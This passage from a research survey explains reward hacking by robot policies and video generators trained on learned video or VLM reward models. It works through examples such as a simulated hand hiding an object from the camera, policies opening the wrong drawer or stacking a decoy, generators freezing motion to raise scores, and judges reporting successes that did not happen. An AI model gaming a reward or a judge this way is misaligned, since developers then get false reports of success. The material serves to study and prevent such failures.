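| 0.5 | 19 | 16 | 65 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 47 | 24 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 84 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 98 | under 1 | 0.90 |

At first, success and lingering increase because both score above the initial average of 0.28. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see it almost triple by β = 0.2 and might not notice that lingering had risen ninefold.

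The success rate peaks near β = 0.2, where the average reward reaches 0.66, the score of a proper opening. Beyond that point, a proper opening scores below average, so stronger optimization raises the reward by replacing successes with lingering.

The speed of this change depends on the size of the scoring error. If the lingering robot also started with three closed frames, it would average 0.69, only slightly more than a proper opening. At β = 0.05, about 52% of attempts would succeed and 48% would linger. Stronger optimization would still eventually favour lingering.

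The result also depends on which outcomes training can change. Suppose the other failures happen because the robot cannot reach the handle, and training does not change that. Training can then only shift attempts between lingering and proper openings, which initially have an average score of 0.74. A proper opening scores below that average, so even weak optimization makes success less common.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts has a similar effect without further training. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for this method in which only the ranking of the scores matters, not the distances between them. In the drawer example, the selector picks a lingering attempt whenever at least one is available, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N for *N* independent attempts. The success rate peaks at about 40% with ten attempts, when the selector picks lingering equally often.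 With 50 attempts, it picks a lingering attempt 92% of the time and a successful one 8% of the time.

### What state-based rewards cannot express

Better frame scores would fix some errors, but a reward that scores each moment separately cannot capture some instructions. Suppose a robot has to press the same button twice, and either of two buttons will do. Nothing visible changes after a press. If pressing the left button earns *a* and pressing the right button earns *b*, the correct attempts earn 2*a* and 2*b*, while a mixed attempt earns *a* + *b*. That is halfway between the two correct totals, so the mixed attempt cannot score lower than both correct ones.

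*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. The result holds for each of three types of task, defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example of an inexpressible task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

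The result depends on what counts as the state. If a light stayed on to show which button the robot had pressed first, a Markov reward could check the second press against it. The result applies to a video reward model that scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, but not to one that uses the whole recording, because the recording contains the history.

Averaging frame scores is even more restrictive than using a Markov reward. A Markov reward can depend on the states before and after a step, so it can distinguish opening a drawer from closing it.

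Many order-dependent tasks may still have a suitable Markov reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues gave only a counterexample for each type of task and did not identify which tasks have no such reward. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a finite set of known states, which a robot's camera images do not provide.

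### From a tie to a wrong preference

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if one gives policy A more reward than policy B while the other gives B more than A. A tie between A and B does not meet this definition, so it may seem less dangerous than a wrong ranking.

But ties lead to wrong rankings when a policy can mix behaviours. Suppose two video generators receive the prompt "a drawer opens", and the reward model averages frame scores as in the invented example. A clip of an opening drawer and the same clip in reverse both score 0.66. The first generator shows the drawer opening in 60% of its clips and a closed drawer, which scores 0.2, in the rest, so its average score is 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.48. The second generator always shows the drawer closing and scores 0.66. The reward model ranks the second generator higher, although none of that generator's clips follow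 the prompt.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is hard to avoid. If training can choose among all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting training to nearly optimal policies does not help. If training chooses from a finite set of policies, however, a reward can ignore some distinctions between them without reversing the true ranking.

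Their theorem covers finite environments and rewards for individual states and actions, so it does not directly cover a reward model that judges a whole video. The definition is also very strict, because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable even if training would never reach either one.

A reward model's accuracy on the initial policy's attempts offers limited protection. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. In the drawer example, suppose lingering should score 0.2 like the other failures, and all the other scores are correct. The reward model is wrong by 0.7 on 5% of the initial attempts, so its average error is only 0.035. After training at β = 0.05, the same model is wrong on about 98%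 of attempts because the policy now lingers in most of them, and its average error is about 0.69.

### When the shortcut does no harm

Skalse and colleagues emphasize that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing imperfect, hand-built rewards led to hacking in only five of nine settings.

On a goal-state task, a reward based only on the last frame may be safe if the ending is visible and the model scores it correctly. "Open the drawer" is a goal-state task, but using only the last frame would not fix the invented example, because the half-open drawer scores 0.9 and the open one 0.8. If those scores were swapped, success would get the higher last-frame reward, but lingering would still get the higher average, 0.80 to 0.65.

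A reward model that ranks success highest can still make a wrong behaviour several times more common if training stops too early. Suppose a proper opening scored 0.95 in the drawer example and everything else stayed the same. At β = 0.2, success would rise to 63% and lingering to about 25%, because both would replace low-scoring failures. Lingering would then fall under stronger optimization, to 16% at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.02.

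The policy may also never discover the exploit. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero. If the initial policy lingered only once in a million attempts, a training run of a few thousand attempts would probably never include lingering. With the original scores and a 10% initial success rate, the formula would raise lingering to only about 0.1% of attempts at β = 0.05. Stronger optimization can remove this protection, since the share would be 62% at β = 0.02. Better learning algorithms can also discover new behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and moved so fast that it broke the simulator.

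Weak selection still increases lingering, but by less than strong selection does. At β = 1, lingering rises from 5% to 9%. Choosing the better of two attempts raises it to about 10%, while success rises from 10% to 18%. Developers might accept that trade if a lingering robot only wastes time, but not if the wrong behaviour could break something.

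## Robot policies that look successful

The robot in the previous section that only appeared to grasp an object was a simulated hand that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so on video it looked as if it was holding the object. The people comparing the clips were fooled, and the reward model learned to make the same mistake.

Similar behaviour can also come from errors in a learned simulator, a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each movement. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot policy trained in such a simulator settled on moving in front of a cube, because the simulator did not model those movements accurately. With better training data for the simulator, the robot's grasps became much more precise. Most of the experiments below use ordinary simulators or real robots, so a false reward there comes from how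 the reward model scores the video.

### Forty tasks learned from a score

Schroeder and colleagues compared SOLE-R1 with other reward models on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot, including opening windows, turning faucets and inserting a pipe. In each task, a robot started with random movements and learned only from one model's rewards.

With SOLE-R1, the robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. The specialized reward models led to almost no success, except that Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced success rates above 40% on four tasks in the Meta-World simulator.

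A robot can fail because the reward gives it too little to learn from, or because it has learned to get reward without completing the task. To tell these apart, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived and true success for each final policy. Perceived success is the highest progress value the reward model predicted during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is calculated the same way from the real reward.

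If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy is exploiting the reward model. This was the main failure with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, both were usually low. SOLE-R1 correctly rated the attempts as unsuccessful, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure one main error. The table shows how each model's failures divide up.

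| Main error | SOLE-R1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees success that the images contradict | 9 | 42 | 38 | 35 |
| Gives credit for looking close to the goal | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Cannot tell the state of a partly hidden object | 29 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

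False positives were the most common error for all three general VLMs. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper next to an object for a grasp. Policies learned to produce views that the models confidently labeled as successes, much as the robot hand did in 2017.

Giving a robot credit for looking close to the goal is the error that best fits the definition of a static shortcut. The gripper may be near the handle, or the object may be lined up with its container, but the robot has not pulled or released anything. This error is hard to distinguish from a false sighting, since a gripper beside a handle can lead to either. Together, the two errors account for 56–60% of the general VLMs' failures and 24% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1's mistakes of this kind tended to stop at moderate progress values. The 100 rollouts cover all the methods, so differences of a few points between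 models mean little.

Missing a brief event is the most clearly temporal error in the table. It usually lowers the robot's reward, so a policy cannot gain much from it. For example, if the model misses the moment when a latch releases, its progress estimate stays flat and the robot loses reward it has earned.

Some robots trained with SOLE-R1 kept hovering near an object or tapping a handle, but this was not reward hacking. The robots were stuck, and the reward model correctly predicted low progress throughout.

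SOLE-R1's training data affected how easily policies could exploit it. Schroeder and colleagues trained one version only on near-expert robot videos, with some parts played backwards to imitate setbacks. Policies exploited this version more often than the full version, by hovering near target objects, lining up poses or hiding their failures from the camera. The full version had also trained on simulated videos in which a robot interrupts a good attempt with random movements. These videos contain many scenes that look close to success but aren't successful, while reversed clips contain few because they show only moments from good attempts.

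The general VLMs in this comparison date from 2025. Newer ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better on RRM-Bench-1K, but that benchmark uses recorded robot videos, which are easier to judge than a policy that is learning to exploit the judge.

Gumbsch and colleagues saw the same pattern with a VLM that gave only a yes-or-no reward. On a nut-fitting task, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded.

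### Full marks for a closed drawer

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of individual errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which scored a real robot's attempts on a scale of 1 to 5.

In one video, the robot has to pull a drawer out, but the gripper fails to grasp the handle and drops to one side, and the drawer stays shut. The model gave this attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it mentioned fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box backwards.

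In another, the robot has to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The last frame shows the monkey above the towel, apparently still in the gripper. This attempt also got 5 out of 5, and the description ended with the gripper placing the toy on the cloth.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. This is a plausible explanation of how a static cue leads the model to report an event that didn't happen, because both videos contain images that would fit a successful attempt. The model also made the opposite mistake. When the robot did open the drawer, the model gave the attempt 2 out of 5, and its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle.

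The researchers then trained a robot arm on both tasks, using three sources of reward. The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel (%) | Open drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
| Human judgment | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward-8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

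Gemini's rewards barely helped with the monkey, as one would expect if holding it over the towel often earned the highest score. But we can't tell from the success rates how much of the damage came from false positives, because missed successes also weaken the signal.

### When a failure earns a reward

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that rewarding failures does more damage than failing to reward successes. The experiments used game agents instead of robots, in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and a navigation task. Each agent had a list of instructions to follow and received extra reward when a VLM found that its behaviour matched the current instruction. These agents often learned less than agents that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

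In this argument, the extra reward is an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. If the agent earns the reward for "pick up the key" without picking it up, the estimate is too high, because the agent still has to go back for the key. If the agent picks up the key and gets no reward, the estimate is too low.

Huang and colleagues use an existing bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best possible one. Estimates that are too high can raise this bound, while estimates that are too low leave it unchanged. Because the bound describes the worst case, the proof shows only that false positives can do more harm than false negatives. In an experiment with deliberately flawed rewards, false positives lowered the agents' final scores more than false negatives did.

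In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents exploited rewards for incomplete tasks. They tended to repeat the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected harder moves that needed good timing.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy to imitate successful attempts, some real and some generated by a learned simulator. People label the real attempts, and a VLM picks out the successes among the generated ones. The policy loses one useful example if the VLM rejects a success, but it learns to repeat a failure if the VLM accepts one. Guo and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf VLM was not accurate enough for this job, so they first trained it further on labelled attempts by their own robot.

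False positives can also end an attempt early. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, trained a real robot arm with either Robometer or RoboReward-4B, the smaller of the two RoboReward models. The chosen model supplied the reward and also ended the attempt when it detected success. RoboReward often gave its top score to the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, so the robot was rewarded for the mistake and lost the chance to correct it.

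Even so, training with RoboReward raised the success rate from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% for Robometer. In a two-stage task, the reward model also determined when the robot moved on to the second stage. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer. Each rate comes from 20 trials, and Liang and colleagues were testing their own model, Robometer, against a rival.

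Missed successes can prevent a robot from learning. SOLE-R1's robots failed mostly because they received too little useful reward, and a robot that starts with random movements has nothing else to learn from. A cautious reward model may be safer for a policy that already succeeds sometimes than for one that has to discover the task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A success rate measures how often a robot does the task, but not what it does the rest of the time. Luo and colleagues measured both in their *CriticHack* experiments.

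A simulated robot was told to "open the middle drawer" when the drawer above was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. These labels came from the simulator's measurements, which the reward models never received.

The robot used a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. At first, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

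Each training run had 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues then tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

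| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In all five runs, training with Robometer made the robot more likely to open the middle drawer, which was the target, but also more likely to open the upper drawer instead. After training, it opened the middle drawer in about 27% of attempts and the upper drawer in 25%. Training with the simulator's reward increased wrong-object failures only slightly, within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the reward.

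The published recipe ends an attempt when Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. It accepted some failures as successes and missed some real successes, as Liang and colleagues had observed with RoboReward. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that had achieved little. In five further runs from a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

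This matches the reweighting rule from the previous section. For the first starting policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Both kinds of drawer opening scored well above average, so training made both more common.

Robometer's overall accuracy did little to reveal that it was barely better than guessing at separating successes from wrong-object failures. Its AUROC was 0.850 across all failures, because most were easy to recognize, but 0.539 for wrong-object failures.

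### Changing the drawer in the instruction

To find out why the upper drawer scored so well, Luo and colleagues gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions. These are its average scores over 3,584 attempts, without the failures in which the robot opened neither drawer:

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
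| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The scores depended strongly on the type of action and hardly at all on the drawer. When the instruction named the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening scored higher than videos of the top one. RoboReward-8B also graded the wrong drawer higher, with an average of 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

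Robometer's training included examples that should have discouraged this. Liang and colleagues paired some videos with the instruction for a different task and set the correct progress to zero. But they drew these pairs from more than a million recordings, so most pairs probably differed in scene and action as well as object. A model can reject such videos without checking which of several drawers the robot opened. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

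The wrong-drawer failure is an appearance failure because the reward models gave credit for a scene that looked like progress, even though the drawer was not the one named in the instruction. One clear image is enough to reveal the mistake, as with the cup on the wrong plate, so these results are not evidence about frame order.

### Two cubes

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy was trained on demonstrations split evenly between stacking the red cube and stacking the decoy, so it chose a cube mostly by its position.

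Luo and colleagues trained this policy with Robometer in three arrangements. The table shows how often the robot stacked the decoy.

| Position of the target | Decoy during training | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Similar red | 20 | 69 |
| Second | Similar red | 18 | 0 |
| First | Similar red or blue | 18 | 0 |

In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks, so Robometer's rewards caused their increase to 69%. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer's rewards raised success to 88% and 84%.

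Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. In the first arrangement, that cube was the decoy. Stacking it scored an average of 0.67, against 0.55 for the target, so training taught the robot to take the decoy. When the two cubes swapped places, the same bias led the robot to the target.

The blue decoy helped because Robometer's score then depended more on which cube the robot had stacked. The policy chose a single position for both decoys, so training on them together favoured the target's position. The similar red decoy may have been hard for the model to distinguish visually from the target, since its colour was 90% of the way from the blue cube's to the target's.

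A developer who tested only the second arrangement would have seen the reward model remove every wrong stack. Luo and colleagues predicted all three results before training, using only the starting policy's attempts.

### On a physical robot

Luo and colleagues also tested the drawer policies, which had been trained only in simulation, on a real robot arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. For each reward, they tested the policies from three runs in 40 trials each, and they tested the starting policy in 120 trials.

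| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| After training with Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| After training with the simulator's measurement | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate but also nearly tripled wrong-object failures. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for the policies trained on the simulator's measurement. The difference of 14.2 points has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size.

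Training used simulated images, so the error could have been an artefact of simulated graphics. To check this, the researchers had Robometer score the real videos of the starting policy. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes 0.34. The sample included only 10 such failures and 13 successes, but the reward model clearly gave high scores to the wrong drawer on real video too.

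### When success falls too

In the main drawer runs, the robot got better at the task but also became more likely to open the wrong drawer. A stricter version of the experiment produced more familiar reward hacking, in which task success collapses.

Luo and colleagues froze the robot's movement model and trained only a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Each sequence tended to produce a certain way of moving, so training could quickly concentrate on the few that scored best. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. When the reward came from the simulator instead, the selector found movements that succeeded 54 times, so good behaviour was available and Robometer's scores led the selector away from it.

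Wrong-object failures did not increase with every reward model or task. They rose in all five drawer runs of this kind with Robometer and in none of the six with LIV, an older model that compares one image with the instruction. Across both tasks, 11 of the 20 runs showed a clear increase. The drawer result does not make LIV a good choice, because its rewards did not reliably raise success either, and wrong-object failures increased in all four of its stacking runs when the decoy was blue.

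### The missing case of reversed events

No robot policy in these experiments was reported to exploit a reward model's insensitivity to the order of events, for example by closing a drawer when told to open it. Most of the tasks end in a visibly different state when the robot succeeds, so a policy has little to gain from doing things in the wrong order.

Huang and colleagues tested the reward models used for their game agents. They joined two recordings of behaviour and the two matching instructions, then swapped only the recordings. A reward model that took order into account should have scored the swapped version much lower, but the scores stayed high. They also stayed high when the recording covered only the first of the two instructions.

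Such a model would reward an agent for repairing a machine before switching it off, even if the instruction required the opposite order. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge did exploit the credit for unfinished tasks, but Huang and colleagues describe no agent that learned to carry out steps in the wrong order. Their reward models relied on CLIP and a video version of it, which are much weaker than current VLMs.

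## Video generators that lose motion to gain reward

A video generator can exploit a reward model more directly than a robot can, because it produces the video itself. A robot has to move something to change what the camera records, but a video generator generates every pixel, so it can show an open drawer that nobody opened or a person who stops in the middle of a step.

Most current video generators start with random noise and remove it in a series of steps. They can be trained with GRPO, which works on clips as it does on a VLM's answers, or with the reward model's gradient, which gives more precise guidance. The generator and the reward model are both neural networks, so a program can calculate how a tiny change to each of the generator's weights would affect the score, then adjust all the weights to raise it. This calculation doesn't work for a robot in the real world, because physical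 objects come between its movements and the video.

Researchers have found that many reward models for generated video are insensitive to frame order. They have also found that some reward models give higher scores to clips with less motion, and have seen video generators exploit this related weakness during training.

### Clips that differ in one property

Video reward models usually learn from people's choices between clips made by different generators. These clips differ in many ways at once, so a model can predict the choices without using information about motion. Li and colleagues built *IsoVRBench* to separate these differences. Each of its 8,000 pairs contains a clip from a strong generator and an altered version that should be worse. The benchmark covers eight kinds of alteration, with 1,000 pairs each, and random guessing would be right half the time.

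Five of the alterations are meant to change a single property. The other three replace the generator with a weaker one, which affects several properties, as in ordinary benchmarks.

The shuffled and held clips provide the strictest control for appearance because they contain no new images. A shuffled clip has the same frames as the original, so the objects, colours, sharpness and match between each frame and the prompt are unchanged. A held clip repeats some of the original frames. Because shuffling is hard to see in a clip with little movement, the researchers used the 1,000 clips with the most motion for the shuffling test.

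The table shows how often two of the nine reward models, a general VLM and human raters preferred the original.

| Alteration | VideoReward (%) | PickScore (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments shuffled | 60.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 100 |
| Frames held | 71.6 | 54.2 | 64.7 | 93 |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7 | 68.3 | 57.5 | 100 |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 74.1 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 98 |
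| Fewer denoising steps | 78.5 | 68.0 | 77.1 | 84 |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 73.6 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 98 |
| Weaker generator | 77.9 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 98 |
| Weakest generator | 64.9 | 79.4 | 76.0 | 100 |

VideoReward was the most accurate reward model on shuffled clips, at 60.8%. Six of the nine models were at or below chance when ties counted as errors, and four were below chance when ties were excluded. LiFT gave both clips the same score in 61% of pairs. A tie gives a generator no extra reward for putting events in the right order, though it does not mean that the model prefers the scrambled clip.

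PickScore scores each frame separately, much like the frame-averaging model in the drawer example. It was the best model at recognizing clips from weaker generators but performed below chance on shuffled clips. The two clips in a shuffled pair probably get different scores only because PickScore samples six frames, and shuffling changes which six.

Increasing the number of frames from four to each model's maximum raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points on shuffled clips and 4.4 on held ones. VideoReward was an exception, reaching 66.1% on shuffled clips and 82.3% on held ones at its best frame counts. GPT-4.1's accuracy on shuffled clips fell by 6.6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that closely spaced frames make repetition easier to detect, whereas detecting a shuffle requires comparing moments that are far apart.

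A correct answer on a shuffled pair doesn't prove that a model used the order of events. Rearranging six segments creates up to five abrupt jumps, and a model could penalize those jumps without detecting that the events are out of order. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer VLMs are much better at temporal questions, so they may also be better judges.

Existing benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on shuffled clips had no significant rank correlation with results on any of five published benchmarks. On three of these benchmarks, a program whose only input was which generator made each clip predicted 74% to 78% of people's choices and beat VideoReward every time. A reward model can therefore do well on such benchmarks by recognizing each generator's style.

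### From moving to frozen in four steps

In video editing, the model receives a clip and an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking man's coat, he should keep walking. Editing rewards often include a score for temporal consistency, which is meant to prevent flicker and objects that change shape. A simple version averages the similarity of neighbouring frames:

C = [sim(f₁, f₂) + sim(f₂, f₃) + … + sim(f_{T−1}, f_T)] / (T − 1)

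Two identical frames have a similarity of 1, so a clip that repeats one frame throughout gets a perfect score.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) tests such rewards with a "motion ladder", which is an edited clip and three versions of the same length with less motion. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice, "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the last version repeats the first frame throughout.

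Average consistency, measured with the image network DINO, rose from 0.869 for the originals to 0.919 for hold-2, 0.950 for hold-4 and 1.000 for frozen clips. In a hold-2 clip, about half of the pairs of neighbouring frames are identical and score 1, so the other half must average about 0.84, below the originals' 0.869. The changes between different frames got larger, but the score rose because there were fewer of them.

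The researchers applied the ladder to 120 edits from eight editing models. They compared learned reward models with a composite reward for temporal consistency, instruction following, and source preservation. They counted how often one of the three altered clips got the highest score. Picking at random among the four clips would give 75%.

| Reward | An altered clip scored highest (%) | Original beat hold-2 (%) | Original beat frozen clip (%) |
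|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 97 | 6 | 1 |
| VideoReward, motion-quality score | 98 | 11 | 7 |
| VideoScore | 80 | 58 | 50 |
| VideoReward, overall score | 76 | 35 | 43 |

The composite and VideoReward's motion-quality score consistently gave higher scores to clips with less motion. For the last two rewards, the first column is close to chance, so they mostly failed to identify the better clip.

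Removing temporal consistency from the composite lowered its figure from 97% to 62%, which confirms that this term caused much of the problem. VideoReward's text-matching score instead dropped as motion disappeared. An overall score can therefore combine a part that penalizes stillness with one that favours it.

Claude Opus 4.8, a general VLM, penalized a complete loss of motion but not a partial one. On edits from another model, UniVideo, it gave the originals an average of 5.29 out of 7 and frozen clips 3.71. It gave hold-2 clips 5.38 and hold-4 clips 5.29.

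In a study with 25 human raters, by contrast, the original won 96% of votes against hold-2 and 98% against hold-4. Two-thirds of the source videos came from an in-house editor that was not part of the main test, so the votes and the table do not cover exactly the same clips. But on the study's own clips, VideoReward's motion-quality score agreed with the majority of raters in only 20% of comparisons with hold-2 and 10% with hold-4.

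This seems to conflict with *IsoVRBench*, where VideoReward's motion score was higher for the original than for a held clip 71.6% of the time. But *IsoVRBench* keeps only 8 to 12 of a clip's 81 frames, which produces obvious stuttering, while hold-2 keeps half. The source videos may also matter. If an edited clip flickers, freezing it removes the flicker along with the motion, and a reward model might score the frozen clip higher. Results from one hold test therefore may not apply to a different kind of video or a milder hold.

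### Training that removes motion

A reward model's preference for still clips does harm if training can lead a video generator to produce them. Li, Gao and colleagues tested this in three ways and called the resulting failure "motion collapse".

The first experiment left UniVideo's weights unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which it generates a clip. After the clip matched the appearance of a reference edit, the next 80 steps aimed to raise only the temporal part of the composite reward. Over those steps, motion fell by 55% while the measured match between the frames and the instruction improved, so a developer who tracked only that match would have seen progress.

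Next, they trained UniVideo's weights by passing the reward's gradient back through the last denoising step. Motion fell by 28% across all the test clips and by 61% in those that had genuine motion to begin with. The 61% figure describes the failure better because nearly still clips have little motion to lose. But that subset appears to be very small, since its reported p-value (0.016) is consistent with six clips.

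With a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, the same composite instead increased motion by 19%. Training this generator on VideoScore reduced motion by 42%, and a reward based on optical flow reduced it by 88%, with losses in all eight test clips. Motion collapse therefore depends on the combination of reward and generator, so a reward that seems safe with one generator may not be safe with another. A reward model designed to detect motion kept the average change in motion below 10% on both generators.

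The third method was best-of-N selection, which generates several clips and keeps the one with the highest score. It caused no comparable loss of motion. Selection can only choose among clips the generator makes, and UniVideo's ordinary outputs did not include any like the deliberately frozen ones. The result might differ with a generator that sometimes produces nearly still clips, or with many more candidates.

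### Still clips from text prompts

Text-to-video generators have lost motion too. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes one case, in a generator with 13.6 billion parameters. One of its rewards was the average score across all frames from HPSv3, a model that judges single images. When this was the only reward, the generator tended towards static videos.

An averaged reward encourages this lingering. Movement tends to blur or distort objects, so a still image may be the easiest way to keep every frame attractive. The team added a separate reward for motion quality, which counteracted the static tendency while HPSv3 continued to improve the images. The only evidence is example clips, with no measurement of how much motion was lost.

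The motion reward also depended on appearance, because the model behind it gave higher scores to videos with certain colours. The team converted videos to greyscale before scoring their motion, so that the generator could not raise this reward by changing colours.

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) report measurements for a different kind of reward, a latent reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation while it still contains noise, without having to produce a finished video. They trained a small generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, while keeping the reward model fixed. "Dynamic degree" in the table is the percentage of test clips that a benchmark program classifies as moving.

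| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The number of moving clips in the 72-clip test set fell from 49 to 20 as the reward rose. Subject consistency, which measures how similar the subject looks from frame to frame, improved because there was less motion. Including this score in a benchmark average therefore partly rewards the loss of motion.

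In another run, which used a fixed reward model, the share of moving clips had hardly changed after 500 steps, but image quality had dropped from 67.91 to 60.01. Without a term that kept the generator close to real videos, the clips blurred by step 15 and developed grid-like patterns by step 24. In two runs that kept updating the reward model, dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20, so a developer who stopped either run before the drop would have concluded that it increased motion.

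Su and colleagues attribute these failures to distribution shift. Training moves the generator towards outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where high scores no longer indicate quality. By step 500 of the run in the table, the reward model gave generated videos an average score of 0.753 and real ones 0.554. Distribution shift could explain the failures without a static shortcut, and they report no shuffle or hold test of the reward model. Their results show that a learned reward can rise while motion disappears, but are weaker evidence about which visual cue the reward model used.

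### Confident motion along the wrong path

A generator can also exploit a reward model that scores movement highly. In *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a generator receives a picture of a maze and must produce a video of a ball travelling from the start to the goal. The researchers trained it first on demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning with different rewards.

One reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM that judged whether the video solved the maze. The generator learned to show the ball moving smoothly and purposefully along plausible but incorrect paths, and the VLM gave these videos high scores. In one example, the VLM gave a clip with visible glitches full marks and reported that it had none.

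The other rewards used a program that tracked the ball and compared its route with the correct one. The table shows results on regular mazes.

| Training | Followed the correct path exactly (%) | Reached the goal (%) | Steps correct before the first mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 |
| Then VLM reward | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Then path-checking reward | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

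Reinforcement learning with the VLM's reward made the generator worse. The path-checking reward nearly doubled the share of exact solutions, so the generator could improve with a suitable reward.

This failure differs from motion collapse because the generator exploited the appearance of purposeful motion rather than stillness. A frozen clip would show the ball stuck at the start, but the wrong videos contained plenty of motion, so a penalty for missing motion would not have helped. The judge needed to compare the ball's path with the walls, and some of the errors it missed might have been visible in a single frame.

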